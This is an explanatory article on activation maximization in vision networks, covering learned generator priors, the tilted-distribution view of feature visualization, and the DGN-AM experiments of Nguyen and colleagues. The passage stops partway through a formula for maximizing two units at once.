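# Learned generative image priors for activation maximization

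## Activation maximization and why it needs an image prior

Activation maximization is a method for finding out what one part of a vision system responds to by searching for an image that excites that part as strongly as possible. The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat a range of images while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) take that experiment as the model for later work on artificial networks in their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*.

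A *unit* is whatever the search targets. It may be a single artificial neuron, a channel (one detector applied at every position in the image), a classifier's output for a class such as "candle", a learned direction in the space of a network's internal responses, or a living neuron recorded with an electrode. A unit's *activation* is its numerical response to an image, which for a living neuron is its firing rate.

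People also run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most. This is useful, but the collection has to resemble the network's training images, and it may not include the most informative image. A photograph also contains many things, so it is hard to tell which of them the unit responded to. Building the image from scratch should help. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that optimization separates what causes a unit's response from what merely occurs alongside those causes.

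For an artificial network the search is easy to set up. Write the image as a list of pixel values x and the activation as a(x). Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in neural networks, gives the derivative of a(x) with respect to every pixel, that is, how much the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Starting from random noise, the search repeats one small step:

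x_new = x + ε · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here ε is a step size, and the loop ends when the activation passes some threshold or the steps run out. The procedure works like training a network, except that it changes the image and keeps the network's weights fixed. The survey credits *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) with introducing the method.

The resulting image also depends on which number the search maximizes. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by maximizing the raw scores, and the usual explanation is that a search can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' scores. But an image that maximizes the raw "hartebeest" score will probably also raise the "impala" score, since the two antelopes look alike,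 so the image may not show what is distinctive about the unit.

### Fooling images and hand-written penalties

Optimizing pixels without an image prior produces high activations but useless images. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) applied gradient ascent to a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. This produced "fooling images", which the network assigned to a class with 99.99% confidence but people mostly could not recognize. An evolutionary algorithm, which only mutates images and keeps the best, gave similar results, so gradients are not the whole cause. With an encoding that favours regular patterns, its images reached a median confidence of 88.11% across the classes, about the same as natural photographs.

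Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a class given an image, which only requires dividing up the space of images. The region assigned to "starfish" can be vastly larger than the part that real photographs of starfish occupy, and nothing keeps a search for high confidence within that part. A model that also estimated p(x), the probability of the image itself, could discount improbable images. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this in 2014 because no generative model handled data like ImageNet well.

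The search therefore needs an *image prior*, which is anything that makes it favour some images over others regardless of the unit. The early priors were hand-written penalties. The search maximizes a(x) − R(x) instead of a(x), where R(x) grows with, say, the differences between neighbouring pixels or the number of extreme pixel values. Blurring the image slightly at every step, or shifting and rotating it at random, has a similar effect. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several such regularizers to make optimized images more recognizable, and combining them produced clearer images.

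These penalties bring limited improvement. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their 2019 survey that they correct only the local statistics of an image, such as its smoothness and colour. A search for "bell pepper" will then produce fragments of decent pepper skin scattered over the frame instead of a whole pepper. Penalties on fine detail also suppress legitimate edges together with the noise. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) ran two standard methods of this family on newer architectures, including a vision transformer, and still got highly repetitive patterns.

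### Searching over the codes of a generator

A *learned prior* replaces the hand-written rule with a model trained on images. The usual form is a *generator* G, a network that takes in a vector of numbers z, the *latent code*, and puts out an image G(z). The search now runs over codes instead of pixels:

find the z that maximizes a(G(z)) − R(z)

Each step goes forward through both networks and then back. The generator turns the code into an image, and the unit's network turns the image into an activation. Backpropagation then carries the gradient from the unit to the image, as before, and onward through the generator to the code. By the chain rule,

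∂a(G(z))/∂z = (∂G/∂z)ᵀ · ∂a/∂x

where ∂a/∂x is the familiar pixel gradient, taken at x = G(z), and ∂G/∂z records how each pixel moves when each number in the code moves. The code takes a small step along the result, minus the gradient of the penalty R(z). Both networks stay frozen throughout.

The extra factor removes any part of the pixel gradient that no small change to the code could produce, which includes most of the static in a fooling image. A search over pixels can separately change each of the 154,587 values in a 227 by 227 pixel colour image. The code in a well-known version of the method has 4,096 numbers, each of which affects many pixels together.

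Three families of generator are common in this work. An *autoencoder* has an encoder network that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from it. Training minimizes the difference between the original and the copy, and the decoder can afterwards serve as a generator. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that nothing organizes the space of codes, so a code drawn at random usually decodes to something meaningless. A variational autoencoder fixes this by pulling the codes towards a simple bell-shaped distribution during training, but its images are rather blurry.

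A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a random noise vector, called the latent code, into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether a given image is real. Training continues until, ideally, the discriminator can do no better than guess. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues) compares the two networks to counterfeiters and police. A GAN can produce images but doesn't provide a probability for a given image, and if training goes badly, it may map many codes to the same image. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) uses a hybrid, a decoder that had been trained partly against a discriminator.

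*Diffusion models* are trained by adding more and more noise to photographs and teaching a network to remove it a little at a time. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, settling the rough layout first and the detail later. At each step, the network in effect gives the direction that would make the noisy image more probable. A search can add a second push at every step, for example towards a higher activation. Many diffusion models also accept a text prompt, which the search can vary too.

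### How a prior gets into the picture

Such a generator can shape the result through the range of images it can produce, the probability it assigns to codes, and the point where the search starts. Each of these affects the image differently.

The *range of the generator* is the set of all images it can produce, and a search over codes can only find images in this set. If the image that most excites the unit lies outside the range, the search will return the best substitute inside it, with no sign that a better image exists. A search using a generator trained only on faces would presumably return some face for a unit that detects wheels.

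The penalty R(z) constrains the search more softly, usually by encoding which codes are likely. Penalizing the squared length of z, for instance, is equivalent to assuming that codes follow a Gaussian distribution centered on zero. The search can still select an unlikely code, but only if its activation is high enough to offset the penalty. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues interprets the older methods in the same way. Under that interpretation, even a pixel search without a penalty has a prior, which treats all images, including television static, as equally likely.

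The starting point matters because gradient ascent climbs towards a nearby local maximum. The effect seems modest when the start is random noise, since the survey reports that runs from different random images often converge to similar results. It should be larger when the start is a recognizable picture. Some researchers have begun from an average of real photographs. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualizes features inside a diffusion model, first generates an image while steering the model towards the feature, then encodes that image and starts its ascent from the encoding. Görgün and colleagues observe that areas irrelevant to the target stay mostly unchanged in their pixel-based method. A viewer can ignore such areas if they still look like noise, but parts left over from a finished starting picture look like content.

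### The lawn mower and the grass

If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass strongly activates a unit, we can't tell from the photograph whether the unit responds to the mower alone or also to the grass. Nguyen and colleagues gave this example in 2016 as a reason to synthesize images. They argued that if an image made from scratch to excite the "lawn mower" output contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. Their synthesized image of a lawn mower contained grass.

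The inference assumes that only the unit caused the grass to appear. This is fairly plausible for a search over pixels, since a penalty on rough textures does not favor lawns, but it is not certain. Görgün and colleagues describe how grass can activate channels across many photographs of birds although it is irrelevant to a unit for beaks, and ordinary activation maximization does nothing to discourage such irrelevant features. The 2016 images, however, came from a generator trained on ImageNet photographs, where lawn mowers presumably tend to stand on lawns. Such a generator might add the grass by itself once the code specifies a mower, and the mathematics of how that can happen needs separate treatment.

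Olah and colleagues wrote that learned priors give the most photorealistic visualizations, but that a viewer may not know "what came from the model being visualized and what came from the prior". They arranged the known methods on a spectrum from weak priors, which avoid misleading correlations but give images unlike anything the network processes in use, to strong priors, which give realistic images but reintroduce those correlations. The photographs themselves are at the strong end. This is a problem for the lawn-mower argument, because the better the generator imitates its training photographs, the closer the search comes to picking one of them, which brings back the ambiguity that synthesis was supposed to remove.

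The generator does not always fill in whatever usually belongs in a scene. The 2019 survey describes a search over a generator's codes for images that would make a captioning network output the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches and trees but no birds, even though the generator could have added one. This suggested that the network's captions could mention a bird when none was present. The researchers confirmed this fault by editing the bird out of a real photograph, after which the caption still mentioned one.

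*Realism* is how closely an image resembles natural photographs, and *faithfulness* is how far it shows what the unit responds to and nothing else. Learned priors clearly improve realism. It is harder to tell whether details such as the grass under the mower are faithful. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with control experiments in 2016, and the results supported faithfulness. Three years later the survey still listed the question as an open problem, noting that a powerful prior may raise the risk of misleading visualizations and that researchers needed rigorous ways to evaluate them.

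## How a generator can add structure that the unit does not need

With real images, it is hard to work out how much of the grass under the lawn mower is due to the unit and how much to the generator, but a few lines of algebra can separate their contributions when each image consists of only two numbers.

### A generator that cannot separate two features

Let an image be x = (stripes, hooves), where each number gives the strength of one feature. A linear unit computes a weighted sum of the two, a(x) = w·x. We limit the length of x to at most 1 so that the activation can't grow without bound. A unit with weights w = (1, 0) responds only to stripes, so a search over all images within this limit finds (1, 0), which has an activation of 1.

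Now suppose the search has to go through a generator trained on nothing but zebras. In its training images stripes and hooves always came together, so its code is a single number z that moves both equally:

G(z) = z · (1, 1)/√2, with z between −1 and 1

The search does best at z = 1, which gives the image (0.71, 0.71) and an activation of 0.71 instead of 1. A hoof unit, with w = (0, 1), gets the same image and the same activation. The pixel gradients of the two units are different, (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the chain rule takes the dot product of each with (1, 1)/√2, which is 0.71 in both cases. From the same start, the two searches therefore take identical steps, so neither the image nor a full record of the search distinguishes the two units.

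Every unit whose two weights have a positive sum gets this image. For example, a unit with w = (0.8, −0.6) activates less when hooves appear, but its image still shows hooves at full strength, with an activation of 0.14. Only the component of w along the generator's range affects the search, so the difference between the two weights has no effect.

The low activation suggests a problem only if we know that 1 was possible. For a real network, nobody knows the highest activation that a recognizable image could reach. A search over pixels will often reach a higher activation than a search through the generator, but the resulting image may be static, so the gap is hard to interpret. Editing the generated image is more informative. Erasing the hooves leaves (0.71, 0), so the stripe unit stays at 0.71 while the hoof unit falls to 0. The edited image lies outside the generator's range, so a search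 through the generator could not have found it.

### Features that tend to occur together

Generators trained on a broad collection of photographs can produce stripes without hooves, but they assign more probability to stripes and hooves together. A simple model treats natural images as draws from a Gaussian distribution p(x). Let the two features, stripes and hooves, each have mean 0 (so that negative values mean "less than usual") and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary separately and together, then has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1).

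The *tilted distribution* reweights natural images by the exponential of the unit's activation:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β a(x)) / Z

β sets how strongly activation counts, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For a linear unit, the exponent is −½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x + β wᵀx. Completing the square gives −½ (x − βΣw)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − βΣw) plus a constant. So q is still a Gaussian with covariance Σ, but its mean has moved from 0 to βΣw. For the stripe unit with β = 2, the mean is 2 · (1, 0.8) = (2, 1.6).

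The hooves have risen to 1.6 even though the unit gives them no weight. The distribution of natural images can be split into p(stripes) · p(hooves | stripes). The tilt changes only the first factor, because the activation depends only on stripes. The second factor stays the same, and images with strong stripes usually have hooves. This holds even if the distribution isn't Gaussian and the unit isn't linear. Whenever a unit responds to only some features, the tilted distribution gives the other features the same probabilities, conditional on those features, as natural images do. For example, if a unit responded only to lawn mowers, the tilted distribution would include grass under them as often as photographs of those mowers do.

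The opposite error is also possible, where a feature that the unit needs fails to appear. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels of brain recordings. Only the first channel differs between two experimental conditions, but the noise in the channels is correlated, so the second can be used to cancel noise in the first. The best linear classifier has weights (1, 2), and its output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. Yet the condition's pattern in the data is (1, 0). If natural images had the covariance of that noise, a unit with weights (1, 2) would have a tilted mean of β · (0.42, 0), so the feature with the larger weight would not increase at all.

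Haufe and colleagues convert weights to patterns by multiplying them by the covariance of the data, just as Σ multiplies w above. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses this conversion to find which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder's decisions.

### When the correlations can be undone

Since the tilted mean is βΣw, multiplying it by Σ⁻¹ gives back the weights, scaled by β. Here Σ⁻¹ has rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), all divided by 0.36, and multiplying it by the tilted mean (2, 1.6) gives βw = (2, 0), where the entry for hooves is 0.

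Neuroscientists have long used this correction, which they call reverse correlation. They show a neuron many random stimuli, average the stimuli weighted by the neuron's response, and multiply by the inverse covariance of the stimuli. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, worked out when this is valid. With Gaussian stimuli, it recovers the direction of w even if the response is a nonlinear function of w·x. It also works for any stimuli if the response is linear, but it fails for natural images when the response is nonlinear.

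Their simulation of a neuron that fires when w·x passes a threshold shows how badly the method can fail. They used patches of photographs as stimuli and computed the weighted average exactly, so neither noise nor a shortage of data could explain the failure. The corrected estimate overlapped the true filter by only about 0.14, where 1 would be perfect. Another method, which looks for the direction that carries the most information about the neuron's spikes, reached 0.92 from about 50,000 spikes.

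The tilted distribution meets both conditions for failure. Natural images are not Gaussian, and the weight exp(βa) is nonlinear even if a is linear. The correction still holds approximately for a very small β, but activation maximization is used to get high activations, which require a larger β.

Sharpee and colleagues also simulated a neuron that fires if either of two patterns is strong, whether the pattern is light on dark or dark on light. The images that excite it average out to zero, so there is nothing to correct. Units deep inside a network are probably more like this neuron than like a single filter. Their gradient changes from image to image, so there is no single w to recover.

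A restricted range is even worse, because it can leave Σ without an inverse. In the zebra generator, the two features have a correlation of 1, so Σw is the same for the stripe unit and the hoof unit. If the correlation is strong but below 1, Σ has an inverse, but it magnifies errors. At a correlation of 0.8, estimating the average hooves as 1.7 instead of 1.6 gives the stripe unit a hoof weight of 0.28 instead of 0, compared with a correct stripe weight of 2.

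### Why the tilted distribution is the natural one to ask for

So far the exponential has come from nowhere. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive it from a requirement: among all distributions of images whose average activation is at least m, find the one closest to natural images. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

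KL(q‖p) = the average, over images drawn from q, of log(q(x)/p(x))

which is zero when q and p are the same and grows when q favours images that are rare under p.

The proof compares an arbitrary candidate q with the tilted distribution, written q_β. A KL divergence is never negative, and log q_β(x) = log p(x) + βa(x) − log Z, so

0 ≤ KL(q‖q_β) = KL(q‖p) − β · (average activation under q) + log Z

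Any candidate q that meets the requirement has an average activation of at least m, so KL(q‖p) ≥ βm − log Z. The tilted distribution q_β attains this lower bound if β makes its average activation equal to m. Every other candidate has a larger divergence from p, since KL(q‖q_β) is zero only when q and q_β are the same distribution.

In theory, the right β is easy to find. The average activation rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of the activation under q_β, so one can raise or lower β until the average reaches the target m. If natural images already average m, β is 0 and the distribution is unchanged. *Learning FRAME Models Using CNN Filters* (2015) used the same principle to build statistical models of images and traced it to 1997 work by Della Pietra, Della Pietra and Lafferty.

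The derivation also explains why hooves appear in the example with stripes and hooves. The tilted distribution has an average activation of 2 and a divergence from natural images of 2. A Gaussian with the same spread but centred on (2, 0), which represents stripes without extra hooves, has the same average activation but a divergence of about 5.6. Leaving out the hooves makes the images much less natural, so a method that minimizes divergence from natural images adds them.

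Zhou and colleagues equate faithfulness with average activation, and the two distributions score equally on that measure. If faithfulness also means leaving out what the unit does not respond to, the less natural distribution is more faithful. Their framework precisely describes the trade-off between activation and realism, but it has no term that penalizes superfluous content.

### One optimum, a threshold or a sample

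Most activation maximization returns a single best image. The image that maximizes a(x) − R(x) is the peak of a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − R(x)), and its appearance depends on the penalty R(x). In the Gaussian example, a penalty of xᵀΣ⁻¹x/(2β), which accounts for the correlation, puts the optimum at (2, 1.6), so the image includes hooves. A cruder penalty on the squared length of x, |x|²/(2β), puts it at (2, 0). Nguyen and colleagues show that this cruder kind of penalty only shrinks the image slightly towards the average image at every step. It contains no information about zebras, so it cannot add hooves, but it also cannot make the result look like a photograph.

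Another objection to single optima, from Zhou and colleagues, is that the peak of a distribution may be nothing like a typical draw from it. In a standard Gaussian with d dimensions, the most probable point is the origin, but almost all draws lie about √d away from it. The chance of a draw landing within half that distance is at most exp(−9d/64), which is below 10⁻²⁵⁰ for a code of 4,096 numbers. An image can therefore be the best by the search's own criterion and still lack the variety and detail of typical draws.

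A single image may also mislead about what a unit detects. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose optimized image showed eyes and downward curves, as if it detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimized several images at once, rewarding them for differing from each other. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur. Photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. However, rewarding difference can add unrelated details to the images.

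Another way to get many images is to keep every natural image whose activation is above a threshold, which is roughly what people do when they collect a unit's top photographs. Among distributions that contain only images above the threshold, this one is the closest to the natural image distribution p. But the tilted distribution with the same average activation is at least as close to p, because it is the closest of all distributions with that average.

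Zhou and colleagues compared the two in a toy example in which each "image" is a point in the plane. The natural distribution consists of four equal Gaussian blobs centred on (±2, ±2), each with a standard deviation of 0.8. The activation depends only on the point's direction from the origin. It is 0 towards the upper-right blob and rises to 8 in the opposite direction. They adjusted the threshold and β until both methods had the same average activation, then measured total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event.

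| Average activation | Distance from natural images, threshold | Distance from natural images, tilted | Shift when the target rises by 0.08, threshold | Shift when the target rises by 0.08, tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.203 | 0.150 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.418 | 0.314 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.620 | 0.510 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

The tilted distribution stays closer to the natural one than the threshold method does, and it changes less when the target moves. Thresholds also tend to collect images that only just pass. At an average activation of 7, 1.9% of images from the threshold method were within 0.05 of the threshold, compared with 0.8% from the tilted distribution, counting only images above the threshold in both cases. At an average activation of 5, the shares were practically equal. These differences are moderate and come from a two-dimensional toy example, and it is unclear how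 large they would be for photographs. But for bell-shaped activations, Zhou and colleagues prove that the threshold method becomes increasingly sensitive as the target rises, while the tilted distribution's sensitivity stays constant.

In the same toy world, single-image optimization strayed far from the natural distribution. That comparison deserves less weight because the "penalty" used in the optimization simply favors points higher in the plane, regardless of where the blobs are.

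The tilted distribution is hard to sample from, and Zhou and colleagues do it approximately with EnergyDPS, a method that steers a diffusion model. Even exact sampling would not remove the hooves. Among images with a stripe value of 2, the hoof value averages 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so only about 4 in 1,000 fall below the average for natural images. A viewer with a grid of nine samples would almost certainly conclude that the unit responds to hooves.

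### Two questions about a unit

Whether that conclusion is a mistake depends on what the viewer wanted to know. If the question is which natural images excite the unit, the tilted distribution is a good answer. Images that excite the stripe unit do tend to have hooves, so anyone predicting which pictures in an ordinary photo collection will activate it should want to see the hooves.

Samples from the tilted distribution do not show which parts of the images the unit needs, because they vary features only in combinations that are common in nature. Whether the unit needs hooves, for example, depends on how its activation changes when the hooves are removed and everything else stays the same. Someone would need to know this to predict whether a classifier will still recognize a zebra whose hooves are hidden by long grass.

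The missing information can in principle be recovered. Rearranging the definition of the tilted distribution gives βa(x) = log(q(x)/p(x)) + log Z, so someone who knew both densities could compute the activation of any image that p allows, up to a constant, and compare images with and without hooves. The correction with Σ⁻¹ works in the Gaussian case because the densities are simple. In practice, a viewer has only a handful of pictures from q and a rough idea of p, and nobody can write down the density of photographs.

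Zhou and colleagues generated images at increasing activation for a learned feature of DINOv3, a large vision model. Weakly activating images showed green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often without a ball, and strongly activating ones showed a tennis ball in varied surroundings. Zhou and colleagues take this as a warning against looking only at extreme activations, which would under-represent the court. That is a fair account of which images excite the feature, but it doesn't establish why the court appears. The court might excite the feature a little, or the diffusion model may have supplied it as a common setting for tennis balls. Erasing the court and measuring the activation again would help to decide.

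Zhou and colleagues also concede that a prior over natural images may favour naturalistic explanations while "missing non-natural but model-relevant evidence". In the formula, q(x) is zero wherever p(x) is zero, however high the activation. Even a perfect natural-image prior would almost entirely exclude fooling images, though they excite a classifier's outputs very strongly. Since no one has a perfect prior, a trained generator takes the place of p, and "closest to natural images" becomes "closest to what this generator produces". Zhou and colleagues accept that the resulting explanations hold only relative to the prior they chose.

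## Deep generator networks: optimizing the code of a feature inverter

In 2016 generative models still struggled with image datasets as varied as ImageNet, so activation maximization had few learned priors to choose from. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a network that co-authors Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had trained to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's internal features. Its method, deep generator network activation maximization (DGN-AM), searches for features that this network turns into an image strongly activating the target neuron. Neuroscientists later used the same generator in most of their experiments with monkeys.

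### Training the generator

The features come from CaffeNet, a minor variant of the classifier AlexNet. CaffeNet begins with five convolutional layers, in which each unit receives input from one patch of the image. Next are three fully connected layers (fc6, fc7 and fc8), in which each unit receives input from the whole image. The last layer, fc8, outputs a raw score for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The fc6 layer describes an image with 4,096 numbers, replacing any negative values with zero.

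Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, trained a generator G to run this step backwards. It receives the fc6 features of a photograph as its latent code and has to return the photograph. The name *DeePSim generator* comes from their term "deep perceptual similarity metrics". For a photograph x with code z, training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

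L = 0.01 · ‖C(G(z)) − C(x)‖² − 100 · log D(G(z)) + 0.000002 · ‖G(z) − x‖²

The feature loss (left) passes both images through a comparator C, CaffeNet cut off after its fifth convolutional layer, and measures how far apart the resulting features are. The adversarial loss (middle) falls as the discriminator D gives the generated image a higher probability of being real. The image loss (right) compares pixels. The adversarial weight looks large only because the other two losses sum errors over many positions.

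Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained versions without some of the losses. The image loss alone gave blurry pictures, because the fc6 features don't record exactly where each hair or leaf is, and the image that minimizes the squared error is an average over all the possible positions. Adding the discriminator made the pictures sharp, but the objects in them no longer matched the originals, since any natural-looking image close to the blurry average would satisfy both losses. Combining the image loss with the feature loss instead gave very noisy pictures, because many unnatural images share the features of a given photograph. All three together worked best, although the image loss mostly made training easier to tune.

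The generator has to invent detail because the code doesn't fully specify fine texture, and the adversarial loss rewards filling it in plausibly. Each training code was paired with only one photograph, so the generator learned to produce one image per code. Dosovitskiy and Brox note that adding noise as an input doesn't make it produce different images for the same code. A viewer sees one version of the fur or foliage and can't tell which parts of it the code determined.

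The discriminator constrains the overall layout much less. It averages its features over the whole image before classifying it, because Dosovitskiy and Brox wanted it to respond to local statistics. They also trained a variational autoencoder with the same losses, and the images it generated from random codes had realistic textures but lacked global structure. This suggests that such a generator produces realistic texture from almost any code, but produces a whole object only if the code specifies one.

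### The search over codes

With the generator frozen, DGN-AM looks for

the z that maximizes a(G(z)) − 0.005 · ‖z‖

where a is the activation of the target unit. For a class, the activation is the raw score in fc8. The search starts from a random code and repeats the usual step, forward through both networks and back to the code. Each time it also moves the code slightly towards zero, which is the effect of the penalty, and clips it so that each number stays between 0 and an upper limit of its own. It stops after a chosen number of iterations.

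Nguyen and colleagues clipped each of the code's 4,096 numbers to between 0 and three standard deviations of the corresponding CaffeNet feature, which they measured on ImageNet's validation photographs. They call this clipping a "primitive prior on the code space" and found that it substantially improved the images.

The penalty and the clipping treat each number in the code separately and ignore which features tend to occur together in photographs, so the search may settle on a combination that no photograph would produce. The generator seems to repair some of these combinations. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, trained a similar generator and found that decoding a code into an image and encoding it again removed even a large amount of noise. They suggest that the generator could map unrealistic codes back to realistic-looking images. An image may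 therefore look natural even when the code found by the search does not correspond to anything natural.

The same paper reproduced the original DGN-AM results, including the tendency of searches from different starting codes to end in the same composition, which its own method was meant to fix. For the thistle-like cardoon, the composition was a close-up of a single plant against a green background. The images were not copies of training photographs. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the nearest training photograph of the same class, both in pixels and in the features of all eight CaffeNet layers, and found no sign that the method had memorized any.

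### Why fc6 codes gave whole objects

Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained similar generators for other layers, and Nguyen and colleagues tried four of them. Codes from the third and fifth convolutional layers typically produced fragments of an object repeated across the image. Codes from fc6 and fc7 produced much more coherent objects, and the fc6 images looked best.

Activation maximization works better with fc6 codes, even though convolutional codes reproduce photographs more accurately. On a scale where 100% is the average distance between two unrelated photographs, the pixel error was 43% for the fifth convolutional layer and 55% for fc6. In a code taken from a photograph, the features in different regions already describe parts of the same object, such as a robin. Activation maximization has to create the whole code. In a convolutional layer, each number describes only a small region, so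 the search improves each region separately and nothing determines whether the picture contains one robin or four. An fc6 feature depends on the whole image, so changing it can alter the number, size or position of objects across the image.

Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that convolutional codes are harder to optimize because they have many more dimensions. The difference probably matters less for the fifth layer, which has 9,216 numbers after pooling, little more than twice as many as fc6.

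The fragments may excite a unit about as well as the whole object does. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, compared the generators for all eight layers, using a search that needs activations but no gradients. For most target units, the generators for the fourth convolutional layer and above reached similar activations, though fc8 was somewhat behind its neighbours. Their search differs from DGN-AM's, and they did not rate how coherent the images were. Still, the result gives little reason to think that fc6 images are coherent because units respond more strongly to coherent images, and some of the coherence probably comes from the choice of code.

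Nguyen and colleagues went further and took their images as evidence that CaffeNet captures an object's global structure right up to its output layer. This contradicted an earlier hypothesis that classifiers often ignore global structure and learn only telltale colours and textures. Their conclusion would follow only if the structure in the images came from the classifier, so they tested whether it did.

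### Units trained on altered photographs

For this test Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes. Half of these were the ordinary ImageNet classes, and the other half contained altered ImageNet photographs. Each network had its own alteration:

- In one, they cut every photograph into quarters and stitched the quarters back together in random order.
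- In another, they reordered the colour channels from red-green-blue to blue-red-green, which gave objects false colours.
- In the last, they blurred the photographs with a Gaussian filter of radius 3.

They then visualized the outputs for both ordinary and altered classes, using the same generator as before, trained on unaltered photographs. The images for ordinary classes often showed coherent objects with natural colours and sharp textures. Those for altered classes showed cut-up objects, false colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network.

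Within each network, the two groups of outputs shared the same generator, search and lower layers, and differed only in the photographs they were trained on. The scrambling or the false colours must therefore come from the unit. The experiment also shows that the generator can produce pictures quite unlike ordinary photographs. The DeePSim generator is far less restrictive than the one trained only on zebras, at least for these three properties.

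The generator may still add properties of its own. A network that has to separate ordinary goldfish from cut-up goldfish must respond to how the parts are arranged. The test therefore shows that properties a unit depends on appear in its image. It doesn't rule out the problem with hooves, where a property appears although the unit does not depend on it.

Testing for that would require units whose activation doesn't depend on some property of the image. For instance, one could train a network on photographs with randomly reordered colour channels, so that colour carried little information about the class, and then check whether the images generated for its units still had natural colours. If they did, the generator would have supplied the colours. Nguyen and colleagues did not run such a test.

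The ordinary classes in these networks have a similar limitation. Their outputs were trained not to respond to cut-up objects, false colours or blur, which encouraged them to respond to whole, naturally coloured or sharp objects. The original CaffeNet was not trained to make those distinctions. If the image for its "table lamp" output shows a whole lamp, the output may require one, or the generator may produce a whole lamp by default when the output does not depend strongly on wholeness.

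In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the colour result to detect bugs. A bug that reorders the colour channels before images reach a classifier might not noticeably affect its accuracy, but the false colours would show up in synthesized images. Their illustration appears to come from the same experiment, in which the network had to distinguish false colours from true ones. A network with the bug would receive only false colours and would not have to make that distinction, so its synthesized images might reveal the bug less clearly.

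### Whole buses and partial buses

Many DGN-AM images don't show a whole object. Images for the dog classes often showed blobs of fur instead of a four-legged animal, and the "school bus" image showed a bus off to one side. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know whether the method had failed or the units lacked a standard view.

They chose five classes with this problem: school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest. They split each class by moving all its canonical photographs, such as those of a complete bus or a standing terrier, into a new class. They then used data augmentation, which makes varied copies of existing photographs, to bring each of the ten resulting classes up to the usual 1,300 or so images, and trained a network on all 1,005 classes.

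The outputs for the new classes were canonical images, including an entire school bus with wheels and windows, an Irish terrier standing and a tabby cat seen from the front. The outputs for the remaining photographs were partial views like the earlier ones. Canonical photographs had been rare in all five original classes and were more common in classes whose images had shown the standard view from the start.

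| Class without a canonical image | Canonical photographs | Class with a canonical image | Canonical photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling (a finch) | 49% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an image lacks a standard view because the unit has learned from varied photographs. The percentages fit this, but they come from ten classes picked after looking at the images, and cup and joystick differ by only one percentage point. The retraining is better evidence because the same generator drew a whole bus for one output and parts of a bus for another, so it doesn't complete every bus by default.

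The new classes were unusual, though. If 2% of about 1,300 school bus photographs were canonical, the new class was made from about 26 originals. Its output unit also had to distinguish whole buses from other school buses, so the complete view again defined the class. Like the altered photographs, this experiment shows that the images reflect the photographs a unit was trained on, but it does not test whether the unit's activation depends on the road under the bus.

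### Details that come and go

Two of the paper's smaller experiments come closer to that question. In one, Nguyen and colleagues visualized CaffeNet every 10,000 iterations during training. The images for "swimming trunks" at first showed people against a blue ocean, then gradually changed to show the clothing itself by around 300,000 iterations. The generator stayed the same throughout, so the change must have come from the classifier. This is very similar to the case of the lawn mower and the grass, and here the generator apparently did not attach the background to the object every time. But this is only one class, judged by eye from a video, and nobody checked the result by removing the ocean from real photographs.

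The other experiment searched for images that excite two units at once. Adding the two activations together usually let the easier unit take over, so that a search for "bell pepper" and "candle" could return a pepper with no candle. Nguyen and colleagues therefore maximized

a₁(G(z)) + a₂(G(z)) − λ‖z‖ − γ|a₁(G(z)) − a₂(G(z))|

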